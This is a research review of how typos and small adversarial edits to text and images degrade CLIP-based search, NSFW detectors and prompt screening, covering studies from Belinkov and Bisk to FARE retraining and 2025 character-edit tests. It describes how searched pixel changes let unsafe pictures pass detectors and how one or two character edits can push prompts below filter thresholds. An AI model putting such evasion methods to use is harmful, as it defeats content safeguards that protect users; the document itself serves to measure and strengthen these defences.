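Researchers usually measure the size of such a change by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is one edit away from "Helo" and "Hallo" and two edits away from "Haloo". By this definition, swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "infromation" for "information", takes two edits. Several of the studies below count a swap as a single edit, so their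 "one edit" allows slightly more change.

Using only the 26 lower-case letters, one edit can turn "bicycle" into 383 different strings (7 by deletion, 175 by replacement and 201 by insertion), and two edits can produce tens of thousands.

Suppose a filter recognises 382 of a word's 383 variants. A random typo will produce the remaining one about 0.3% of the time, but someone who can try every variant will always find it. The filter's accuracy on this word is 99.7% for random typos and zero for worst-case edits, so a test result means little unless we know which of the two was measured.

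Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define the worst-case figure precisely. Let x be a text with the correct label y, B(x) the set of its permitted variants, and f the model. Then

robust accuracy = average over all x of min { 1[f(x′) = y] : x′ in B(x) }.

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the variant x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the minimum, a text counts as a failure if the model mislabels even one variant. Long texts have too many variants to check, so most researchers run a limited search. The accuracy they report is therefore an upper limit, because a better search might find more failures.

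### Errors in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on real and artificial misspellings. They collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners, then used them to replace every word they had a recorded error for in French, German and Czech texts. For the artificial errors, they swapped letters ("nosie" for "noise"), scrambled whole words, or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

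They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. One of their German-to-English systems, Nematus, used byte-pair encoding, the kind of tokenizer that CLIP also uses. Its score fell from 34.2 to 10.7 with real errors, to 3.4 with one swap per word, and to 0.6 with one keyboard typo per word. A native German speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that the same system could not.

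These texts contained far more errors than an ordinary search query. The real errors alone replaced about 40% of the German words. The scores therefore show that the weakness exists, but an operator can't use them to estimate how much damage one typo does.

The study also found that training on one kind of error may not help with another. When Belinkov and Bisk trained a simple French system on keyboard typos, its score on such typos rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on real errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. Many of the real French errors involved accents, grammatical endings, or words that sound alike, which random keyboard typos rarely reproduce.

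A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), had more success by training on a mixture of artificial errors. This recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real misspellings. The same training made no significant difference on another test set, so a developer who trains on artificial typos should still test on real ones.

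### Spelling correction and its limits

An obvious remedy is to correct the text before it reaches the model. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate, first running the misspelled texts through Google's spelling checker and accepting its top suggestions. This helped somewhat for French and German. For Czech, the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and the translations became slightly worse.

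Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested spelling correction against deliberately chosen errors. They used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tried every permitted edit until the classification changed. They could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside a word, but could not change short words or the first and last letters of any word. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" made BERT classify one positive review as negative. With one edit per review, BERT's accuracy fell below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

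The team had compared BERT with models that look up whole words. A whole-word model treats every word missing from its vocabulary as the same "unknown" word, so hundreds of different misspellings have the same effect. BERT splits words into pieces, so almost every misspelling gives it different input, and an attacker has more edits to choose from. BERT was more accurate than the whole-word model on clean reviews (90.3% against 79.2%) but less accurate after the most damaging edit (45.8% against 58.6%).

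Pruthi and colleagues then put their own spelling corrector in front of BERT. It predicts each word from its first letter, its last letter, the unordered set of letters between them, and the surrounding words. Swapping inner letters doesn't change this input, and accuracy under swaps was as high as on clean text. Inserted letters lowered accuracy more. Across all types of edit, the corrector restored accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for After the Deadline, an existing spelling checker.

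| Test | Correct spelling | Misspelled | Misspelled, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk: French, real errors (BLEU) | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| Belinkov and Bisk: German, real errors (BLEU) | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Belinkov and Bisk: Czech, real errors (BLEU) | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues: film reviews, worst single edit found (accuracy) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 75.0% |
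| Jones and colleagues: six language tasks, up to one edit in every word (accuracy) | 86.2% | 6.6% | 35.3% |

The corrector that protected BERT best got 10.6% of words wrong and restored BERT's accuracy to 75.0%, while a version that got only 6.9% wrong restored it to 73.0%. The first corrector replaced every word it didn't recognise with "a", which left an attacker fewer outcomes to exploit. This works for film reviews, where other words usually convey the same opinion. It would be a poor choice for a content filter, because the unrecognised word in a short query may be the only one that names the unwanted subject.

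Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, again without changing the first or last letter. Under this rule, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. Against this much larger set, BERT with a corrector like Pruthi's was only 35.3% accurate. Its true robust accuracy is probably lower, because the search for variants that fool the model was limited.

An alternative was to give similar words a shared code. "Aut", for instance, could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", but if both words have the same code, it doesn't matter which one the writer meant. A system that gave every word the same code would be immune to typos but unable to tell words apart, so the method balances resistance to typos against the ability to distinguish words. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.3%, which is an exact figure because the codes leave few enough variants for a computer to check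 them all. Accuracy on correctly spelled text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%.

In an image filter, that drawback would probably appear as false alarms or confused results. "Ber" could stand for "bear" or "beer", so the most cautious version of the scheme would give both words the same code, and a search for bears could no longer exclude pictures of beer.

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that typo-correctors withstand worst-case edits only if the attacker follows strict limits on which edits are allowed. Someone trying to get past prompt screening has no reason to follow them, so a corrector is more useful against a moderator's accidental errors.

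### Typos in text search

Dense retrieval is the method closest to CLIP's image search, but it ranks stored text passages instead of pictures by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) note that people expected such systems to handle typos well, because a tokenizer can always break an unfamiliar word into known pieces, but nobody had tested this for BERT-based ranking.

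Researchers used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with 6,980 test queries, and changed one word in each query by a random character insertion, deletion, replacement or swap. Recall@1000, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results, fell from 94.0% to 71.2%, so the share of missed passages rose from 6% to almost 29%.

The ranking of the results suffered more than recall. MRR@10, a standard measure of ranking, fell from 0.296 to 0.141. It is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. A moderator who inspects only the first results would notice the worse ranking sooner than the loss in recall.

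Recall also fell for a conventional keyword search, which looks for exact words, from 85.7% to 69.6%. One typo therefore removed nearly all of the neural system's lead in recall. The largest losses came from typos in the words that determined the query's topic. About 300 queries did better with a typo, generally because it was in an unimportant word.

The altered queries were artificial, but the test set also contained a few real typos. For one of these, "sydeny climate", the system failed to rank the relevant passage in the top thousand. Zhuang and Zuccon then trained a second version with typos in half of the training queries, and it ranked the passage 127th. Its recall was 85.7% on the altered queries and stayed at 94.0% on correct ones.

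In their 2022 paper, Zhuang and Zuccon replaced BERT's tokenizer with a small network that builds each word's vector from its characters. They also trained the system to score passages for a misspelled query as it would for the correct one. Together, these changes further improved results on misspelled queries. This time they also collected 60 real misspelled queries from a search engine's log, with corrected versions. The sample is small, but it is better evidence about ordinary users than thousands of random edits.

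These percentages don't carry over to CLIP, which has a different tokenizer and training and compares text with pictures. In 2025, researchers tested CLIP's image retrieval on queries with one or two changed characters. Researchers disagree about which changes such tests should include. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* criticizes work on defending CLIP against character-level attacks for relying on inserted symbols and digits that real users seldom type. It studies everyday misspellings and rephrasings instead, which suits testing a moderator's search tool better than testing prompt screening.

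### When an edit changes the meaning

A changed result is an error only if the text still means the same thing. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) let a search change any two characters in a caption, and several of the edits changed the meaning. "Stop" became "shop", "bananas" became "bandanas", and the image generator drew pictures that matched the new captions. Counting these as failures would make a model look more fragile than it is.

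Earlier studies had limited the permitted edits, for example by allowing only neighbouring keys or protecting the first and last letters. These limits make an edit look more like a natural typo, but they don't prevent "bear" from becoming "beer". In 2024, Chanakya, Harsha and Singh introduced a rule against edits that create a new English word.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted the rule for their tests of image retrieval and image generation. Their program counts the English words before and after an edit, using the word list in NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. It accepts the edit only if the count falls, so it allows changing "bicycle" to "bicyle", which removes an English word, but not "bear" to "beer", which replaces one English word with another.

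The rule allowed "grads" and "smurf" because its word list doesn't contain them, although both mean something to a reader and possibly to CLIP. It would also allow deleting the space in "a board", because that reduces two English words to one, even though "aboard" means something else. Results obtained under the rule can therefore still include a few cases in which the model was right.

Random typos cause the same difficulty in text search. Zhuang and Zuccon give an example in which a random replacement turns "search typo" into "search type", which is a valid query for something else. Some of the loss they measured must come from such cases, though they don't report how much.

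Excluding edits that turn one real word into another is right for judging a model, which can't be expected to find bears when the query is "beer". But it is too lenient for judging how well a moderator's search works in practice. A moderator who mistypes "bear" as "beer" still misses the bears, and a simple spelling checker won't flag the mistake because "beer" is a real word.

The need to preserve meaning is also why the 2025 team changed characters rather than whole words. Other researchers had tried to mislead models by replacing words with others that had similar embeddings. But words with different meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. Hou and colleagues reported in 2023 that 56.5% of their own attacks of this kind changed the meaning of the sentence.

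Character edits did much better in the check by Pruthi and colleagues, where human readers found that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. However, the readers judged only whether a review was positive or negative. Changing "bear" to "beer" can leave a film review just as favourable, but it would change the object an image filter looks for.

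## Early 2025: detectors tested with altered images

LAION's NSFW detector and nearest-neighbour detection take no text, so anyone who wants to get a picture past them has to alter the picture itself, much as they might misspell a text search. In February 2025, Croce, Schlarmann, Singh and Hein published *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, which measures how well such detectors withstand small changes to an image. They presented it that April at an IEEE conference on machine-learning security in Copenhagen.

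### What the tester changed and what the tester knew

The nearest-neighbour detector stored 1,500 examples labelled neutral, pornographic or suggestive, and gave each new picture the label of the most similar example. The researchers tested it on neutral and pornographic pictures outside this set, first unaltered and then with small changes to the pixels.

A digital picture stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A search program could change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For an unsafe picture, it looked for changes that moved the picture's embedding closer to the embeddings of harmless pictures.

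Croce and colleagues describe such changes as not noticeable. That may be slightly too strong, because Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Robust CLIP* that an attentive user could notice changes half as large. This matters little for a filter, since people who see the picture online have no original to compare it with.

The program had access to the encoder but not to the detector's stored pictures. The researchers consider this realistic because many systems reuse the same public encoders, and outsiders wouldn't know which examples an operator has stored. Anyone can download CLIP and compute how a change to a picture moves its embedding.

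### How many unsafe pictures the detectors still caught

The team compared ordinary CLIP with two retrained versions and with DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three encoders and was further trained on human judgements of which pictures look alike. In the table, "caught" means the detector labelled an unsafe picture pornographic, and "passed" means it labelled a harmless picture neutral.

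| Encoder used by the detector | Unsafe, unaltered: caught | Unsafe, altered: caught | Harmless, unaltered: passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% |
| DreamSim ensemble | 95.6% | 5.4% | 88.6% |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% |
| CLIP retrained with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% |

DreamSim's three encoders gave almost no more protection than one, so adding ordinary encoders doesn't help much against someone who has access to all of them.

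If an operator sends pictures labelled suggestive to a human reviewer, only unsafe pictures labelled neutral get through. Altering the images raised the share of unsafe pictures labelled neutral from 0.2% to 89.0% for ordinary CLIP, and from 1.2% to 18.6% for the version retrained with FARE.

The same technique can make harmless pictures look unsafe to a detector. Ordinary CLIP labelled 89.2% of harmless pictures as pornographic after such changes, and the FARE version labelled 34.2% that way. The researchers were more worried about unsafe pictures that escape detection.

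### The LAION detector

LAION's detector labels pictures only as safe or unsafe, so the team left the suggestive class out of this comparison. The detector caught 99.6% of unaltered unsafe pictures but only 28.2% of altered ones. The search program had used the detector's CLIP encoder but not the small network that LAION trained to turn embeddings into scores. When the team gave the program that network too, the detector caught 0% of the altered pictures.

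Anyone can download this network too, so the 0% figure is more relevant to an operator who uses the detector unchanged. The 28.2% figure better fits an operator who trains a private classifier on a public encoder.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested several safety classifiers and found the same weakness. They used pictures that each classifier had labelled correctly and limited the changes to 1% of the range, about a third of the limit in the 2025 experiment. Random changes of this size made almost no difference, and LAION's detector still labelled 99.9% of the pictures correctly. After the strongest search for changes that cause errors, LAION's detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker each labelled at most 0.1% correctly.

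A simplified calculation shows why random and deliberate changes differ so much in effect. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the 2025 tests, contains 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Suppose that a detector's score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by either w or −w. Changing every number by 8 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 8 · 150,528 · w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only 8 · √150,528 · w, about 388 times smaller. CLIP's encoder is more complex, but it behaves roughly like such a sum for very small changes. A detector can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against a deliberate change.

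Qu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in writing. Under the most damaging search for image changes, it still labelled 45.8% of pictures from the web correctly. A version that the team trained further on its own labelled pictures always labelled at least 92.6% of the team's test set correctly. These results may overstate the models' resistance. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and Schlarmann and colleagues made a later version of LLaVA produce a text of their choice in all 150 trials. Their image changes were slightly smaller, but their search was 100 times as long.

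### Retraining the encoder with FARE

The retrained encoder that held up best as a detector had gone through FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training on worst-case inputs, and it repeats three steps:

1. A fixed copy of the original encoder computes the embedding of an unaltered picture.
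2. A search finds a small alteration that moves the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from that original embedding.
3. Training adjusts the new encoder to reduce the distance.

With φ₀ for the original encoder, φ for the new one and ε for the largest permitted change to any number in the picture, the quantity to reduce for a picture x is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all pictures z that differ from x by at most ε in every number.

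The unaltered picture x is itself one of the permitted pictures z. If L(x) is small, the new encoder must therefore also place the unaltered picture close to its original position. This is why the new image encoder still works with CLIP's existing text encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a limit on how much the match with any text embedding v can change, which implies

|cos(φ(x), v) − cos(φ₀(x), v)| ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖.

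If retraining moves a picture's embedding by 5% of its length, for example, the picture's cosine similarity with any phrase changes by at most 0.1. That is still enough to require new thresholds, since LAION chose between cutoffs only 0.01 apart (0.28, 0.29 and 0.3).

FARE needs no labels or captions. Schlarmann and colleagues trained with it for two passes over the ImageNet images, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The encoder in the 2025 test was trained on images whose color values had each been changed by up to 4 steps, but its 75.0% result is for changes of up to 8 steps.

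TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with their category labels, which can distort the embeddings of subjects outside those categories. When the 2025 team applied both methods to another version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, the TeCoA detector caught only 32.2% of unaltered unsafe pictures, while the FARE detector caught 94.8%.

FARE also makes CLIP less accurate on unaltered pictures, although the NSFW test barely shows this. Across 13 general picture-recognition datasets, the 2025 encoder's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. In the 2024 experiments with ViT-L/14, accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A filter for unusual subjects could therefore lose more from FARE than it gains. FARE doesn't change the text encoder, so it doesn't help CLIP handle misspelled queries.

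### Blocking a picture if either detector objects

The 2025 team then combined LAION's detector with the nearest-neighbour detector based on FARE, blocking a picture if either one flagged it as unsafe. The altered pictures in this table come from the search run without knowledge of LAION's classifier.

| Detector, two classes only | Unsafe, unaltered: caught | Unsafe, altered: caught | Harmless, unaltered: passed |
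|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% |
| Nearest neighbour with CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbour with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| LAION detector and FARE combined | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

The researchers obtained the 91.0% by altering each picture separately against each detector and counting it as caught if at least one detector recognised the version meant to fool it. They call the figure a lower bound because a real attacker needs a single version that fools both detectors, which is harder. But the bound holds only for attackers who don't know LAION's classifier. If an attacker knows it, LAION's detector may catch nothing, and the lower bound drops to the 82.8% that the other detector catches alone.

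Adding the second detector also raises false alarms from 1.8% to 10.4% of harmless pictures. Suppose these rates held for LAION-5B, and that 176 million of its 5.85 billion pairs were unsafe, as in the earlier calculation. If nobody had altered any pictures, the second detector would discard about 490 million more harmless pairs and catch about 350,000 more unsafe ones, or roughly 1,400 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe pair caught. If someone had altered 1% of the unsafe pictures, the combination would catch about 1.45 million more unsafe pairs, with about 340 extra false alarms for each. The estimate for unaltered pictures is very rough, because the difference between 99.6% and 99.8% is only one or two test pictures.

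Croce and colleagues think the loss of harmless pictures is probably acceptable for a dataset as widely used as LAION-5B. That is reasonable if the builder expects deliberate manipulation or wants to exclude illegal material. The loss is harder to justify on a social platform, where each false alarm blocks somebody's post. The team also didn't report who is affected by the extra false alarms, and LAION's detector alone flags images of women far more often than images of men.

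### A firearms filter and the limits of the test

To see whether the results extended beyond sexual content, the team built a filter for firearms. It stored 500 pictures of guns and 500 of animals and everyday objects from Flickr, then searched for guns in ImageNet. With ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 99.1% of unaltered gun pictures and 9.9% of altered ones. With FARE, it caught 98.0% of unaltered pictures and 92.4% of altered ones. But FARE had an advantage, because its retraining had used ImageNet and probably included these same pictures.

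FARE's results were less favourable in searches for pictures of the same landmark. The team scored searches on a set of Paris landmarks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right pictures rank near the top. Altering the query picture cut ordinary CLIP's score from 74.6 to 2.4, and FARE's only from 64.1 to 58.6. But FARE scored about ten points lower than ordinary CLIP on unaltered queries, so an operator who rarely faces manipulated pictures might prefer ordinary CLIP for such searches.

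The researchers call their NSFW experiment a proof of concept. They stored only 1,500 pictures because downloading more pornography to their servers was problematic, and they expect a larger store to improve the results. The stored pictures and the test pictures came from the same public collection, so accuracy on an operator's own material may be lower. The NSFW test covered only one kind of alteration, a small change to each pixel. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image changes could also reverse the classifications of moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. It advises using such services as one layer among several. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that two other commercial detectors missed slightly altered pictures, in a test of only ten images.

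### Follow-up work in 2026

Several teams have since tried to improve the retraining. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to search for harmful changes, and reports better resistance than earlier methods across 16 datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on FARE and TeCoA by training several copies of CLIP's image encoder and keeping their embeddings aligned.

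*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on altered web pictures and their accompanying text, which is closer to how CLIP originally learned. In a preliminary experiment with ViT-B/16, the retrained encoder recognised 56.1% of unaltered pictures and 33.6% of altered ones, averaged over 14 datasets. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 1 step, an eighth of the limit in the 2025 NSFW test.

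Better scores in general recognition don't guarantee a better NSFW detector. In the 2025 experiments with ViT-B/16, TeCoA was slightly more accurate than FARE on altered pictures from general datasets (26.4% against 23.5%), yet it missed most unsafe pictures, even unaltered ones. Operators therefore need to test a new encoder on the material their filter is supposed to catch.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) instead strengthens the matching of known images. It deals with deep perceptual hashes, which neural networks compute. Its method, DualShield, made attacks on eight such hashes less successful without retraining the networks. An operator could use it to recognise altered copies of images already on a list.

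## Mid-2025: retrieval tested with one or two changed characters

FARE made CLIP's image encoder harder to mislead but left the text encoder unchanged. In June 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues from Lausanne and Tübingen published a similar study of the text encoder, which they presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The team included three of the four researchers behind the detector tests. In one experiment, they measured how often CLIP still finds the right picture after a program changes one or two characters in the query. The result applies most directly to image search.

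### The queries and the search for damaging edits

The queries were 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with about five human-written captions. A typical caption is "The people are posing for a group photo." For each caption, CLIP ranked a set of MS-COCO pictures by their cosine similarity to it. Recall@1 is the share of captions whose own picture ranked first, and Recall@5 is the share whose picture ranked in the top five.

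A program then looked for an edit that would pull the caption towards an unrelated subject. With f for the text encoder, S for the original caption and T for the unrelated text, it searched for the altered caption S′ with the highest value of

cos(f(S′), f(T)), where S′ is at most k edits from S and the edits create no new English words.

The team set k to 1 or 2 and used three target texts describing a pyramid, a man kicking a stray dog, and teenagers vandalizing a statue. The rule against new English words still allowed digits, symbols and stray letters in the middle of a word.

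As in the detector tests, the program needed access to the encoder but not to the stored pictures. It tried only some of the possible edits and selected them for similarity to the target text, which lowers the right picture's rank only indirectly. The recall figures below are therefore upper limits on CLIP's recall under the worst possible edits.

### Recall for three sizes of CLIP

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, from OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP). The table gives the results for the unmodified models, averaged over the three target texts.

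| Model | Recall@1, no edit | Recall@1, one edit | Recall@1, two edits | Recall@5, no edit | Recall@5, one edit | Recall@5, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.11% | 37.31% | 30.66% | 73.79% | 62.67% | 52.76% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.64% | 47.81% | 39.26% | 81.29% | 72.22% | 63.35% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.64% | 47.93% | 37.51% | 82.22% | 72.71% | 61.82% |

One edit lowered ViT-L/14's Recall@1 by almost a quarter, and two edits lowered it by 38%. These are large losses for such small changes. The caption about the group photo has 40 characters, including the full stop, and one edit replaces only one of them.

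Larger models did better on correct captions but lost about as much to the edits. With two edits, ViT-g/14 lost 23 points of Recall@1, while ViT-L/14 lost 18. The share of searches in which the correct picture was missing from ViT-g/14's first five results rose from 18% to 38%. With one edit, ViT-H/14 put the right picture first slightly less often than ViT-L/14 did with none, so a single changed character cancelled the benefit of the larger model.

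The larger models still beat the smaller one on edited captions, so these results are no reason to avoid the larger models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the OpenCLIP models also had different training data, from LAION.

With 1,000 queries, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The losses of 9 to 23 points are too large to be chance, but the small difference between the two larger models after two edits could be. Some of the published percentages are more precise than 0.1 points, the smallest step possible with 1,000 queries, so they may be based on more captions than the paper reports. The margin of error would then be smaller.

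The choice of target text made little difference. After two edits, ViT-L/14 had a Recall@1 of 28.88% with the text about the dog, 30.68% with the one about the statue, and 31.90% with the one about the pyramid. These average 30.49%, slightly less than the 30.66% in the main results. Since such different targets lowered recall by similar amounts, much of the loss probably comes from the caption losing its own meaning, whatever the target, though three targets are too few to be sure.

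### How an edit lowers a score

A little geometry shows why an edit can affect a filter with a fixed threshold differently from a ranked list. Let q be the embedding of the original query and q′ the embedding of the altered one, both scaled to length 1, with an angle a between them. The altered embedding is then the sum of a part that points along q and a part at right angles to it:

q′ = cos(a) q + sin(a) r,

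where r has length 1 and is perpendicular to q. For a picture with embedding x, also of length 1, the new score is

q′ · x = cos(a) (q · x) + sin(a) (r · x).

The term cos(a)(q · x) is what remains of the original score. The term sin(a)(r · x) comes from the edit and depends on how well the picture matches the new direction r. A fixed threshold can fail just because the first term has shrunk.

A separate experiment on image generation measured cos(a), which the retrieval results don't include. The program searched for edits that made a caption's embedding as different as possible from the original, without aiming for a target text. With the text encoder of ViT-L/14, the mean cosine between the embeddings of original and altered MS-COCO captions was 0.5585 after one edit and 0.3318 after two.

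Suppose that a filter flags every picture scoring above 0.24, and that a correctly spelled query scores 0.28 with a picture of a bicycle. Suppose also that r · x = 0, so the edit contributes nothing of its own. This is an assumption, not something the team measured. After one edit, the score is

0.28 × 0.5585 = 0.156,

which is below the threshold, so the filter misses the picture.

The next table extends the example to four edits. Its last column shows the value of r · x needed to raise the score back to 0.24.

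| Edits | Mean cosine between original and altered caption | Score if r · x = 0 | r · x needed to reach 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5585 | 0.156 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3318 | 0.093 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2038 | 0.057 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.1283 | 0.036 | 0.21 |

If r · x = 0, the bicycle stays above the threshold only if the cosine is at least 0.24 / 0.28, or 0.86. Few captions would reach that after one edit. Their cosines have a spread of about 0.087, presumably a standard deviation, so most lie between 0.47 and 0.65. On captions from Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, the mean cosine after one edit was higher, at 0.63, but that would still lower the score to 0.178.

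Stable Diffusion XL, a later image generator, uses two text encoders, so the program had to find an edit that changed both embeddings. After one edit, the average cosine similarity was 0.68. A filter that averaged the outputs of two such encoders might be somewhat harder to mislead, although in this example the score would still fall to 0.189.

### Is it reasonable to assume that r · x is zero?

The assumption matters most for a single edit, because an r · x of just 0.10 would keep the bicycle from being missed. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* summarises earlier research which found that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy largely separate regions and are not centred on the origin. An unrelated sentence and picture therefore may not have a cosine near zero, and r · x may differ from zero even if the edit adds no meaning.

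The image-generation experiment suggests how low scores can go. The team gave the altered captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used another version of CLIP to score how well each picture fitted the original caption. The average score, which appears to be the cosine multiplied by 100, was 31.50 with no edits, 27.53 after one, 22.96 after two, 19.45 after three and 17.42 after four. The decline slows towards the end, as would be expected if even mismatched captions and pictures had a cosine of around 0.15.

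If ViT-L/14 has a similar floor, an altered query is unlikely to score much below it, because it would then fit the picture worse than a random sentence does. The values of 0.093, 0.057 and 0.036 in the table are therefore probably too low. But the filter would still miss the picture at a score of 0.15, because any useful threshold has to be above the scores of unrelated sentences to avoid flagging almost everything.

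The value of 0.156 for one edit is plausible as a bad case but may be too low as an average. The edits behind the 0.5585 were chosen to move the caption as far as possible, and some pictures will match r well enough to stay above the threshold. The example shows that changing one character can cause a miss, but not how often this happens.

### When the order of the results changes

A moderator who looks through the first hundred results depends on the ranking rather than a threshold. Multiplying every picture's original score by cos(a) leaves the order unchanged as long as a is less than 90 degrees. The order can change only if some pictures match r better than others.

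Let x be a wanted picture and y a rival that originally scored lower. After the edit, y overtakes x if

r · y − r · x > (q · x − q · y) · cos(a) / sin(a).

At the mean cosines above, cos(a) / sin(a) is 0.67 after one edit and 0.35 after two. Suppose a search for bicycles originally scores a bicycle at 0.28 and a scooter at 0.25, a lead of 0.03. After one edit, the scooter ranks above the bicycle if its match with r is more than 0.020 higher. After two edits, a difference of 0.011 is enough.

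For instance, if r · x is 0.01 for the bicycle and r · y is 0.04 for the scooter, one edit lowers the bicycle's score to 0.165 and the scooter's to 0.173, so the scooter now ranks higher. A filter with a threshold of 0.24 would have flagged both before the edit but would flag neither after it.

The retrieval test measures only changes in ranking. An edit that halved every score would leave Recall@1 and Recall@5 unchanged, but it could disable a filter that relies on a threshold. The fall from 49.11% to 37.31% therefore can't be used to estimate the damage to such a filter, and that damage may be greater.

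An edit to the query can more easily change a picture's rank when many other pictures match the query almost as well. The paper doesn't say how many pictures CLIP searched. A collection of billions contains far more near matches than a benchmark does, so an edit could push a particular picture much further down. But such a collection may also contain thousands of pictures of bicycles, and it doesn't matter to a moderator looking for bicycles if one replaces another near the top.

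*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* gives some independent support to this account. Across several versions of CLIP, search results changed more when the query's embedding moved further. The strength of this relationship varied between models, and small edits such as added punctuation changed the results more than the embedding's movement would suggest.

### Applying the geometry to prompt screening

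The same formula applies to prompt screening, with the user's prompt as the query and the embedding p of a blocked phrase in place of x. If the unedited prompt is identical to the blocked phrase, then q = p, and r · p is exactly zero without any assumption, because r is perpendicular to q. The edit lowers the similarity from 1 to cos(a). At the MS-COCO average of 0.56, a filter with a threshold of 0.6 would block the original prompt and accept the edited one.

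Most prompts contain other words, and r · p can then be positive or negative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran a test closer to this situation than image search is. They used ViT-L/14's text encoder to sort news items into four subjects by comparing each item with phrases such as "Business News". It sorted 54.8% correctly. After the most damaging single edit the program found, it sorted 17.9% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

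This drop probably exaggerates the danger to a prompt filter. The search could create new English words, so some edits may have changed the meaning. An accuracy of 54.8% also suggests that many items were close to the boundary between two subjects, where a small change can switch the result. When the team represented the subjects with pictures instead of phrases, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7%.

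Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder of ViT-L/14, so an edit that misleads a filter built on this encoder may also spoil the picture. The scores from the generation experiment suggest this gives only partial protection. One edit reduced the similarity between the captions by 44%, but reduced the fit between the picture and the original caption by only about 13%.

This may be because the generator uses the encoder's vectors for all the tokens in a prompt, while a filter typically uses one vector for the whole text. Damage to one word can leave the others usable. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a prompt would pass a filter and still produce the blocked subject, because the program selected edits to disturb the caption and the team didn't run a prompt filter.

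Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 0.64% of the pictures made from harmless, unaltered MS-COCO captions and 2.16% after two edits. The team doesn't report whether the additional flags were false alarms or the garbled captions produced unsuitable pictures.

### From MS-COCO to a real filter

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give content filters as a reason for their retrieval test, noting that any false negative can do harm. As examples, they cite Hong and colleagues' study of DataComp's caption filter and the LAION-5B paper, which describes LAION's NSFW detector. Neither filter takes a typed query, so the edits in this test could not cause false negatives in them. The findings are relevant to image search and prompt screening.

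Even for image search, MS-COCO is only a stand-in, as the team acknowledges. It contains ordinary scenes, such as kitchens and tennis players, and no set of unsafe pictures to find. CLIP may handle misspelled words for unsafe subjects better than misspelled kitchen words if people often misspell the unsafe words in web captions, or worse if its training data contained fewer suitable captions. The retrieval test can't show which is true.

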